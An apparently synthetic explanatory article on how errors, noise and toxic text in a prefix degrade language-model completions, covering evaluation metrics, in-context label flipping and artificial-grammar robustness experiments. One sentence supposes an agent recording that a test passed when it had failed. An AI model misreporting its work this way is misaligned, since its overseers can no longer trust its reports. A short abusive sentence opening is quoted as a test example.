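# Robustness of language models to errors and toxic text in the context they complete

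## Auto-completion and the ways its context can be bad

Auto-completion software proposes how to continue a text that someone has begun, such as an email or a computer program. The software considered here is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which others. The text the model receives is called the prefix, or context, and the text it adds is called the continuation.

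Every word of the continuation depends on the prefix, so faults in the prefix can spread to the continuation. A misspelled draft may lead to more misspellings, and if the third line of a program has a bug, the model may write a fourth line that fits the bug. Researchers who study robustness measure how much worse the continuation becomes when the prefix contains such faults, and try to explain why. The explanation is often harder than the measurement, because a model that continues bad text badly may be unable to do better, or it may be producing what usually follows such text.

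### Predicting one token at a time

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a model completes the prefix "So long and thanks for". Given these five words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word: .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". (The figures are illustrative and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.) The software then draws one word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the prefix and runs the model again on the six words, which gives new probabilities: .77 for "the", .17 for "your", .04 for "our" and .02 for "of". It might then draw "the", and the loop continues until the text reaches a set length or the model produces a special end marker.

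At each step, the model computes P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of word i given all the words before it. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, explains that the probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. After "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" is .44 and the probability of "the" coming next is .77, so the probability of "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34.

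This loop never revises earlier words. If the first draw had given "your", that word would have become part of the prefix, and the model could not have completed the title of Douglas Adams's novel, which ends in "all the fish". The model treats a word it has just produced the same way as a word a person typed.

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Chang and Bergen's example, "This is preposterous!", a typical model might treat "this", "is" and the exclamation mark as one token each and split "preposterous" into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A model's vocabulary usually holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Most common English words are single tokens because English dominates the training text. Words in other languages split into more pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A typo can also change how a word splits, so a single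 wrong letter can give the model a different series of tokens.

The random draw has a setting called temperature. Before the probabilities there are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With score uᵢ for token i and temperature τ, the probability of that token is

exp(uᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small τ stretches the differences between the scores, and dividing by a large one shrinks them. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the four candidates after "So long and thanks for":

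| Next token | Raw score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the probabilities that the model learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely token, so the same prefix gives the same continuation each time. Always taking the top token produces generic and often repetitive text. Sampling at 1 occasionally picks something odd, because the many unlikely tokens together hold a fair share of the probability. Temperature therefore matters in studies of faulty prefixes, since at 1 a model can write a strange sentence even after a clean prefix.

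### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token from billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. If the document continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", the loss is −ln .44, about 0.8. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln .08, about 2.5. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the document's token more likely next time.

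Two features of this training procedure are relevant to bad context. First, the loss depends only on the document's text, so if a web page contains a misspelling or a false statement, the model lowers its loss by predicting it. Second, the model always predicts from the document's own words, because the procedure discards each prediction and supplies the actual text before moving to the next position. This method is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model generates text after training, it has to continue from whatever it has written.

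A model with only this training is called a base model. It can answer questions to a degree, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. After "Q: Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:" a good base model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin". But it is still continuing a document, and the most likely document may not be the one the user had in mind. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the base model GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences by writing similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable continuation if the first line belongs to a list of exercises, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the explanation. Fortune (2022) described the difficulty of getting GPT-3 to write what a user wanted as an alignment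 problem in OpenAI's only commercial product.

OpenAI addressed this problem with instruction tuning, which means training a base model further on requests and suitable responses. The tuned version of GPT-3, InstructGPT, answered the same request by starting to tell the story of people going to the moon. Developers usually add a stage in which people, or another model, choose the better of two responses and the model being trained learns to produce the preferred one. The extra training also changes how a model writes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares base and instruction-tuned models, cautions that the training text of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have included other language models' output, so these base models may have picked up some of an assistant's habits.

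An instruction-tuned model still produces its answer one token at a time. When a user asks an assistant for the capital of France, the software puts the developer's standing instructions before the question, labels each part, and passes the whole string to the model as a prefix.

### Where people use completion

Gmail's Smart Compose, which is on by default, suggests ways to finish sentences as the user types. The user presses Tab to accept a suggestion. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, the feature works in five languages, and its predictions may not always be factually correct.

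The predictions in Google's classic search box come mainly from searches people have made, with some help from word patterns found across the web. This older kind of search completion is therefore closer to looking up a list than to writing. Google also uses filters to keep out predictions that are hateful, violent or sexually explicit. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a new search box with AI suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete".

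Code editors rely on completion much more. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot shows a proposed line or block as dimmed text at the cursor, using the current file and other open files as context. Code completion can also use the code after the cursor. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes the training task for this, in which the model receives the beginning and end of a function and learns to supply the missing middle. A fault on either side of the cursor can therefore harm the completion.

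The longest prefixes belong to assistants and agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The model writes either a final message or a request for a tool call. The software runs any requested command, appends the request and its result to the existing text, and gives the whole text back to the model, so the old text is an exact prefix of the new one. One turn of a conversation may contain hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts from the record of all earlier turns. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), from Anthropic, lists what accumulates: tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning.

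When the record grows too long, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in its summary and drops redundant tool output. A summary may well leave out old mistakes, but a wrong conclusion that looks important has a good chance of surviving. That conclusion will then be much more prominent, because the model is continuing from a shorter text.

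### Five kinds of bad context

Researchers have tested models on many sorts of damaged or unpleasant text, which can be grouped into five kinds: surface noise, faulty structure, faulty content, toxic text, and the model's own mistakes. This grouping is useful partly because a good continuation differs from one kind to the next.

Surface noise is damage to spelling, spacing or punctuation that leaves the intended words easy to recover. For example, the best continuation of "So lnog and thanks for" is still "all the fish". This makes typos the easiest kind of bad context to judge.

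A text has faulty structure when each word is fine but the arrangement breaks a rule. Chang and Bergen use the example "the boy eat", where standard English needs "eats". The right continuation is less clear in this case. The rest of the sentence could be in standard English, or it could follow the same pattern, which might be right if the writer is a learner or is quoting someone's speech.

Faulty content is well formed but wrong. For example, a programmer might use the symbol for "or" in a condition where the task needs "and", so the program runs but gives bad results. A prose example is a list of quiz questions with false answers. A completion tool that can only add text at the cursor can't delete the error above it. It can write code that compensates for the bug, or it can write code that would be correct without the bug, in which case the finished program still fails.

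Toxic text is abusive, hateful or threatening. Someone might begin a forum reply with "People like you are too stupid to". This opening has no spelling or grammar errors, and it may contain no factual claim to get wrong. More abuse would fit it well, but most companies do not want their product to write abuse. *Real Toxicity Prompts*, from the Allen Institute for AI, collected 100,000 sentence openings of varying toxicity from the web to imitate the half-written sentences that users give to autocomplete systems.

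The context can also contain the model's own mistakes. For example, an agent may write that a test passed when it failed, and that statement then stays in the prefix for every later step. Such a mistake could be a typo, a bug or an insult, but the model wrote it rather than a person, and pretraining did not train the model to continue its own output.

These kinds can overlap. In JavaScript, "conts x = 5" is a typo for "const x = 5" and also a line that will not run, so it counts as both surface noise and faulty structure. Length is a separate matter. Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, and this can happen even in a transcript with no errors.

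People ask for completions while they are still writing, before they have run the spelling checker or the tests. Unfinished code in particular may contain bugs that its author hasn't noticed. There is no good general figure for how many drafts have faults, but the makers of these tools clearly expect them. According to Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Copilot can suggest repairs for misspelled keywords and for an "or" that should be an "and", and its suggestions can also repeat mistakes in the surrounding code. If faults make continuations worse, a test that uses only clean prefixes will overstate the quality that users get by the share of drafts with faults multiplied by the average loss on those drafts. For example, if one draft in five has a fault and a fault lowers the score by 10 points out of 100, the clean score is 2 points too high on average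 and 10 points too high for people with faulty drafts.

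## What a robust continuation is and how degradation is measured

To measure how much a faulty prefix harmed a continuation, a tester has to decide what a good continuation would have been. This is often hard, except with simple typos. At least four standards are available, and a continuation can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards

Under the imitation standard, a good continuation is whatever would probably follow the prefix in the training text, faults included. Pretraining rewards such continuations. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) predicted that OpenAI's coding model Codex would complete confused code with more confused code, whether or not it could write better. The likely reason, given in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), is that buggy code in the training data probably has more buggy code after it, so a model that predicts bugs after buggy code is imitating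 the data well.

Under the clean-prefix standard, the model should write what it would have written if the prefix had no fault. This standard suits typos. Tests on artificial grammars also use it, checking whether the continuation correctly completes the undamaged prefix.

The no-prefix standard requires, at minimum, that the model do no worse with the faulty prefix than with no prefix. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply it to programming, where the model receives a written description of the task as well as unfinished code. They argue that a good model should treat the code as a hint and, at worst, discard it. Discarding the prefix only works when something else states the task, so it would not work for a half-written email that is all the model has to go on.

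Under the user standard, a good continuation is the one the person wants. This standard matters most for a product, but it is the hardest to test because the prefix is often the only evidence of what the person wants.

One of Dinh and colleagues' examples shows how these standards conflict. A function reads a list of deposits and withdrawals and should report whether the balance ever falls below zero. The clean code adds each amount with "balance += op", and the damaged code subtracts it with "balance -= op". After the clean line, a correct program continues "if balance < 0: return True". Under the clean-prefix standard, the same continuation is best after the damaged line, but the finished program would report an overdraft when given two deposits. A model that accounted for the minus sign could write "if balance > 0", which works because every amount now has the opposite sign. That program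 does what the user asked for, although they might have preferred a corrected line. Under the imitation standard, the best continuation depends on what usually follows such a line, which could well be another bug.

Many robustness tests change the input without changing its meaning, then check whether the model reacts. Here the change alters the meaning, so the fault to look for, as Dinh and colleagues point out, is a failure to react.

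### Cases where the fault is intended

Suppose a novelist is writing a letter from a six-year-old that begins "Deer Santa, I hav bin". The novelist wants more misspellings, and the training text probably has more misspellings after such an opening, so the imitation and user standards agree. A model that followed the clean-prefix standard would spoil the letter. Someone who types "I hav bin" in a job application wants correct spelling. Both drafts contain "hav bin", so only the surrounding text shows which continuation is right.

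A historian might type an unfinished quotation: *The mill owner's letter called the strikers "idle, thieving*. The historian wants the letter's actual words next. If the model does not know them, adding more insults would be typical but would fabricate a quotation, so it would do better to close the quotation and return to the historian's own prose. The clean-prefix standard gives no guidance here, since a politer version of the letter would be false. An automatic toxicity score could also penalize an accurate quotation.

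The minus sign in the banking function may be deliberate too. Some programmers would use the balance to track how much the customer owes, so that a deposit lowers it and a positive value means an overdraft. The natural next line is then "if balance > 0". For this reason, Dinh and colleagues say that an odd operator is a bug only in combination with a continuation that makes the program fail.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, and then a new item to label. When they reversed all the labels in the examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models changed little. They still graded against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%. They treated the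 drop as evidence of an ability, because the larger models had learned a rule from the examples that contradicted their earlier training.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) uses the opposite grading, so a model that always follows the reversed labels scores 100%. Graded that way, the 22.5% would become 77.5%, if every answer was one of the two labels. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, treat much the same behaviour as harmful imitation. GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labelled examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, they found that the model increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples pointed to, which shows it was copying the pattern and not just guessing.

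Whether this is a failure depends on what the user intends. A moderator may use "positive" to mean that a post needs attention, in which case the reversed labels are correct. If the labels are mistakes, a model that follows them is not useful.

The measure also needs to be chosen carefully. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched the reversed labels on 51.6% of film reviews from one collection, about what random guessing would give. It also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the reversed one, which was guaranteed because the two labels always differ.

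### Measures of degradation

Once the tester has chosen a standard, each continuation gets a score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers then make a perturbation, a deliberate and controlled change to the prefix, and compare average scores. If C is the average after clean prefixes, D the average after damaged ones and N the average with no prefix, the usual measures are:

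- absolute gap = C − D
- relative drop = 1 − D ÷ C
- difference from no prefix = D − N

The absolute gap is also called the robustness gap. Suppose one model falls from 80 to 60 and another from 40 to 20. Both have a gap of 20 points, but the relative drop is 25% for the stronger model and 50% for the weaker one. *PromptRobust* (2023) uses the relative drop because absolute gaps are hard to compare across models and tasks with very different starting scores. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as the performance drop rate. A negative drop means the damage improved the score.

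A model that degrades more can still be the better choice for someone with buggy code. According to *Inverse Scaling*, larger Codex models wrote more correct code after subtly buggy examples than smaller ones did, even though the gap between their performance after buggy and clean examples was wider.

Comparing the no-prefix score N with the damaged-prefix score D shows whether the damaged text still helps the model. If D is 60 and N is 50, it does, but if N is 65, the user would do better to delete the draft and start again. The Codex researchers compared prompts with correct examples, buggy examples and no examples. Even with no examples, Codex wrote worse code than it could, so N is not the upper limit of a model's performance.

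In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models documents from a search system and compared each answer with the same model's answer to that question without the documents. They calculated a no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with the documents was at least as good. Every model scored above 75%. A question that a model gets wrong both times also counts as no degradation, so a model that was always wrong would score 100%.

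Comparing single answers can reveal changes that the averages miss. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with clean prefixes and then with damaged ones, and gets 80 right each time:

| | Right after damage | Wrong after damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The absolute gap and the relative drop are both zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as D ÷ C, capped at 1, so this model gets a perfect score. But ten people who would have received a right answer now receive a wrong one. The no-degradation rate for the same two sets of answers is 90%, and 20% of answers changed between right and wrong.

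Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use "flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compared language models with compressed versions of the same models and found that up to 13.6% of answers flipped where accuracy had changed by no more than 2 points. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. They explain this by models being less sure of their wrong answers. When an answer is wrong, the top option usually has a smaller lead over the runner-up, so a small disturbance is more likely to change it, and some of the new answers are right.

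Papers sometimes report rescued and damaged answers separately. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), which tests models on shortened source documents, reports that shortening rescued 19.1% of all answers on one benchmark and damaged 35.7% of those that had been right. These are percentages of different totals, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in accuracy. In the table above, ten rescued answers would be 10% of all answers, but ten damaged answers would be 12.5% of those that had been right.

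Flips can also happen without any damage. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and answers every question twice from an identical prefix, it will get about 32% of the questions right once and wrong once (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The 20 flips in the table would then not be evidence of damage. This problem mostly disappears at a temperature near 0, but at a temperature of 1 the tester has to sample many answers to each question.

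### Stable averages with unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested how irrelevant text affects eight models' answers to 1,690 questions. The questions came from four benchmarks, of which MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple choice and the others, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, are not. Before each question they put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm". A robust model should answer as it would without them. The models used no written reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

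Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different strings of pseudo-words, at a temperature of 1. For question i, the change Δᵢ is the share of right answers with the added text minus the share without it. If a model was right 18 times out of 20 without it and 8 times with it, Δᵢ is −0.5. The researchers then calculated two figures besides the average change:

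- instability = the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions
- worst-tail degradation = the average fall among the 10% of questions that got worse by the most

Ignoring the sign stops gains and losses from cancelling. Chance alone would make both figures positive, so the researchers drew repeatedly from the answers without added text to estimate how large they would be if that text had no effect, and subtracted the result. On MMLU-Pro they found, in percentage points:

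| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
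| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning. Its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2 on any benchmark, while Mistral Large 3's reached 53.2 on GPQA. Gemini's average rose by 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek's fell by 5.9 on SimpleQA.

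Some of the answers that changed were to very easy questions. GPT-5.4 correctly calculated 22 / 2 + 9 as 20 without the added text, but when the text was included, it added 11 and 9 and got 19. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z without the added text and E, the correct answer, with it.

Picking out the worst tenth of noisy results exaggerates the fall, so the researchers also chose the questions with half of the samples and measured the change with the other half. GPT-5.4's figure on MMLU-Pro was then 29.0, close to the 26.2 in the table. Different halves of one model's samples also gave fairly similar results for which questions changed, with an average correlation of 0.73 on this benchmark, but the average correlation between different models was 0.00. A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model are fragile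 for another. A model's uncertainty about a question somewhat predicted how much its answer would change, but barely predicted whether the change would help.

Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens, random web pages and a conversation of 20 unrelated questions and answers also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, so the effect does not depend on nonsense words. The conversation caused the most instability. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. Longer text generally did more harm, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped rising at about 100 tokens.

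Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with a low reasoning setting, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce its worst-tail degradation further. In smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, instability appeared during pretraining as accuracy improved, and the tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B were less stable than their base models.

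These prefixes contained irrelevant text, not errors or abuse, but the result matters for tests of both. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the average drop for each kind of perturbation, including typos, but that average could be near zero even if many answers change. Counting every changed answer could instead overstate the effect of typos. If ten meaningless tokens can flip an answer, some of the flips after a typo may have little to do with spelling. A harmless change of similar size would give a fairer comparison than the clean prefix alone.

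### Matched pairs and solvable tasks

Testers usually take one set of prefixes, damage a copy of each, and compare the model's continuations of the two versions. This keeps topic and difficulty the same, whereas clean questions from a textbook and misspelled ones from a forum would differ in both as well as in spelling. Counting flips also requires these pairs.

Pairing makes the measurement more precise too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend it for comparisons between models, and the same arithmetic applies to two versions of a prefix. For scores X and Y on the same question,

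Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Questions that are easy when clean tend to be easy when damaged, so the covariance is usually positive and the variance of the difference shrinks. In the example with 80 right answers each time, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.20, compared with 0.32 for two unrelated sets of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points instead of 5.7. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing reduced the standard error for digitally corrupted images by about 40%, more than in this example, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition.

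The damaged task must also remain solvable. If a typo turns "the train leaves at 7:15" into "the train leaves at 1:15", the arrival time changes, and a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong under the original answer key. For prose, a tester can show people only the damaged version, ask them to recover the meaning, and drop the items on which they fail.

When an edit introduces an error into a code prefix, one check is needed to show that the edit breaks the original program and another to show that some ending could still make it work. Dinh and colleagues did the first by running each altered program with its original ending and keeping only those that failed a test. This does not establish the second, and they acknowledge that for some prefixes a correct continuation may be impossible unless the model can rewrite the faulty line. One passing program that keeps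 the faulty line shows that the prefix can be completed correctly. If a hundred samples all fail, the task may be impossible or the model may not be good enough, and someone has to try writing the ending by hand to find out.

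## Completing damaged sentences of an artificial grammar

Correctness is much easier to check in an invented language, because the researcher knows all of its rules and a program can decide whether any continuation obeys them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained small models on such languages, damaged the beginnings of sentences, and counted how often the models still finished them correctly.

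### A grammar small enough to check by hand

The languages come from context-free grammars. A context-free grammar has ordinary symbols, which make up the finished sentences, and placeholders. Each rule replaces one placeholder with a short string, regardless of the symbols around it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) defines the probabilistic version as one in which each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for one placeholder add up to 1. A program can then generate random sentences by starting from a single placeholder and applying rules until only ordinary symbols remain.

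A very small grammar, with S as the starting placeholder, might have these rules:

- S → A B, or B A
- A → 1 2, or 2 1
- B → 3 3, or 1 3

Replacing S with A B, then A with 1 2 and B with 3 3, gives the sentence 1 2 3 3. The grammar allows eight sentences: 1233, 1213, 2133, 2113, 3312, 3321, 1312 and 1321. The other 73 strings of length four are errors.

To check a string, a program works upwards from the symbols. In 1 2 3 3, the first pair can come from A and the last pair from B, and A B can come from S, so the sentence is correct. For longer sentences, the program records which placeholders could have produced each short stretch and uses those records to do the same for longer stretches, a method called dynamic programming. The program needs no list of correct answers and accepts every valid ending, such as 3 3 or 1 3 after 1 2.

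Suppose an error turns the prefix 1 2 into 2 2. No sentence starts with 2 2, so the prefix must contain an error. If only one symbol is wrong, the original was either 1 2 or 2 1. Both come from A, so 3 3 is a correct continuation of either. A model can therefore complete the sentence correctly without knowing which symbol was wrong.

Some errors cannot be detected from the damaged prefix. If 1 2 becomes 1 3, for example, the result is a normal start for two other sentences, and a good model would continue with 1 2 or 2 1, neither of which fits the original prefix. Even a perfect model will therefore fail on some damaged prefixes, although this should happen less often when the prefix is long.

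Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars also have only three ordinary symbols, but five levels of placeholders separate the starting symbol from the finished sentence. Each rule produces two or three symbols, and sentences average more than 200 symbols. Several placeholders can produce the same short string, so a reader often can't tell which one a string came from without reading much more of the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person who had all the rules would still need a large piece of scratch paper to analyse one sentence of the hardest grammar.

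### Damaging the prefix and the training data

To test robustness, Allen-Zhu and Li took the first 50 symbols of a correct sentence and gave each a 15% chance of being replaced by a random symbol, which makes 7.5 replacements on average. The grammar has only three symbols, so the random symbol will often be the same as the original, and perhaps five symbols change.

The model received the damaged prefix and wrote the rest of the sentence. The checking program then replaced the damaged prefix with the clean 50 symbols and tested whether the result was a sentence of the grammar. This is a strict form of the clean-prefix standard, because the attempt fails if even one of the hundred or more symbols that the model writes is wrong.

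They ran this test on models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion symbols. Some models saw only correct sentences. For others, Allen-Zhu and Li perturbed a share of the training sentences in one of three ways:

| Training sentences | How the errors arise | Damaged prefixes completed correctly |
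|---|---|---|
| All correct | No errors | about 30% |
| Random symbol errors | Each symbol has a 15% chance of becoming a random symbol | about 79% |
| Random phrase errors | Each lowest-level placeholder has a 10% chance of becoming a random placeholder of the same level | about 82% |
| Regular phrase errors | Each lowest-level placeholder has a 5% chance of becoming the next one in a fixed order | about 60% |

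A phrase error happens before the program applies the last rules. In the small grammar above, A B might become B B, which could then turn into 3 3 1 3. Each pair is well formed, but the two pairs do not belong together. In the regular version, the errors are like those of a writer who sometimes puts "their" where "there" belongs but makes no other mistake with that word.

These scores are for low temperatures, 0.1 and 0.2. They were about the same whether Allen-Zhu and Li perturbed every training sentence or only a tenth of them. A tenth of the training data is still about half a billion symbols, so the models trained on many errors in either case.

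Random symbol errors in the training data are the same kind of damage as in the test, so it is not very surprising that they improved the models. Random phrase errors helped just as much even though they differ from the test damage, which makes that result more informative. Regular phrase errors helped less. This may be because they were rarer or because they were more predictable, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

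The difference between 79% and 82% is too small to rely on. Allen-Zhu and Li generated 2,000 samples for each setting, which gives a standard error of about 1 point, but they trained each model only once, and a second training run could easily reverse the order. The difference between 30% and 79% is far too large for this to be a concern.

### The mode switch

At a temperature of 1, the models trained on errors wrote correct sentences after a clean prefix but always made mistakes after a damaged one. With no prefix, the share of faulty sentences was close to the share in the training data, so a model with errors in a tenth of its training sentences wrote about one faulty sentence in ten. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch.

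The training data explains the switch. The perturbation applied either to a whole sentence or to none of it, so an error near the start made later errors more likely. A model has to use this information to predict the next symbol well.

In this experiment the information is nearly conclusive. Suppose a tenth of the sentences have random symbol errors and, as above, about 10% of the symbols in those sentences really change. The chance that such a sentence has no changed symbol among its first 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After 50 correct symbols, then, the probability that the sentence is a perturbed one falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. A single definite error raises it to 100%, because the other sentences have none. (If every training sentence is perturbed, the model has no error-free mode to learn.)

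A model that makes mistakes after a damaged prefix is therefore doing what its training rewarded. It can complete most of the same prefixes correctly at a low temperature, so its mistakes at a temperature of 1 do not show a lack of ability. In contrast, the model trained only on correct sentences completed only about 30% of them correctly even at low temperatures. It had never had to predict what follows an error, and choosing its most likely symbols did not make up for that.

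### A careful author and a careless one

Most text is less clear-cut than this, because careful writers also make mistakes. The following example is an illustration, not Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

Suppose a model is trained on text by two kinds of author. Careful authors get 1% of words wrong and wrote 90% of the text, while careless authors get 20% wrong and wrote the rest. Given no context, the model should assign a 10% probability to the author being careless and predict an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 3%.

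The model then reads ten words with two errors. A careless author is far more likely to produce this. By Bayes' rule,

odds of careless to careful = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.20 ÷ 0.01)² × (0.80 ÷ 0.99)⁸ ≈ 8.1.

The first factor is the starting odds, the second comes from the two wrong words and the third from the eight right ones. Odds of 8.1 to 1 are a probability of about 89%. The expected error rate for the next word is now 0.11 × 1% + 0.89 × 20%, or about 18%. Other numbers of errors give these results:

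| Errors in the first ten words | Probability that the author is careless | Expected error rate for the next word | Chance that the next ten words are all correct, at a temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 71% |
| 2 | 89% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 20% | 11% |

Most of the change comes with the second error. A single typo is weak evidence of a careless author, because careful authors make one now and then. After two, a model that samples from its learned probabilities will probably make a mistake within ten words, even if it can spell correctly.

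Even with three errors, the model assigns about 80% probability to the next word being correct. If only one word is correct, that word is still the most likely, and a model that always picks the most likely word will write it.

### Why a low temperature brings back correct text

Lowering the temperature has the same effect in the artificial grammars. A temperature of τ raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ (the tenth power at τ = 0.1) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

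Suppose a model has learned about random symbol errors and has inferred with certainty that its sentence is faulty. If the grammar allows only one next symbol, the model gives that symbol a probability of about .90 and each of the two wrong ones .05. At a temperature of 1, the chance of writing 200 symbols without an error is then 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, which explains why the models always made mistakes. The chance of a wrong symbol falls to about one in a million per step at a temperature of 0.2, and to less than one in a trillion at 0.1. The models still failed about a fifth of the time at low temperatures, far more often than this calculation predicts. The damage probably led them sometimes to infer the wrong sentence structure and give a wrong symbol the highest probability, an error that changing the temperature cannot fix.

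Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generalise the argument in *Transcendence*. A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts and samples at a temperature of 1 reproduces their average behaviour, including their mistakes, so it cannot do better than the best of them. At a low temperature, it picks the choice with the most support across the group, as in a majority vote. They prove that even a model trained on a single expert will beat that expert if the expert's mistakes are completely random.

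Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess, with models that learned only from the moves of online games. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its training games.

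The vote only helps if the mistakes are uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states. Suppose the careless authors in the example above spell "definitely" as "definately" 60% of the time. After two errors in ten words, the misspelling has a probability of about 53%, and a model at a temperature near 0 will write it every time. A higher temperature would at least sometimes give the correct spelling.

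This condition probably does not explain the weaker result for regular phrase errors. Those errors all went in the same direction, but each had only a 5% chance of occurring, so the correct phrase was still much more likely than the wrong one. The models may have been trained on too little random damage.

### From invented languages to real ones

The experiment used small models and languages without meaning, so the scores are exact, but it is hard to say how they would carry over to English. English should be easier in some ways. A typo such as "lnog" is obvious, whereas in a language with only three symbols a wrong symbol looks just like a right one. English grammatical structure is also simpler. Sentences in a standard collection of analysed English average 28 symbols, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with only 135,000 parameters could learn a grammar drawn from that collection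 with about 95% accuracy. English is harder in other ways, because errors can concern facts or tone, which no program can check against a list of rules.

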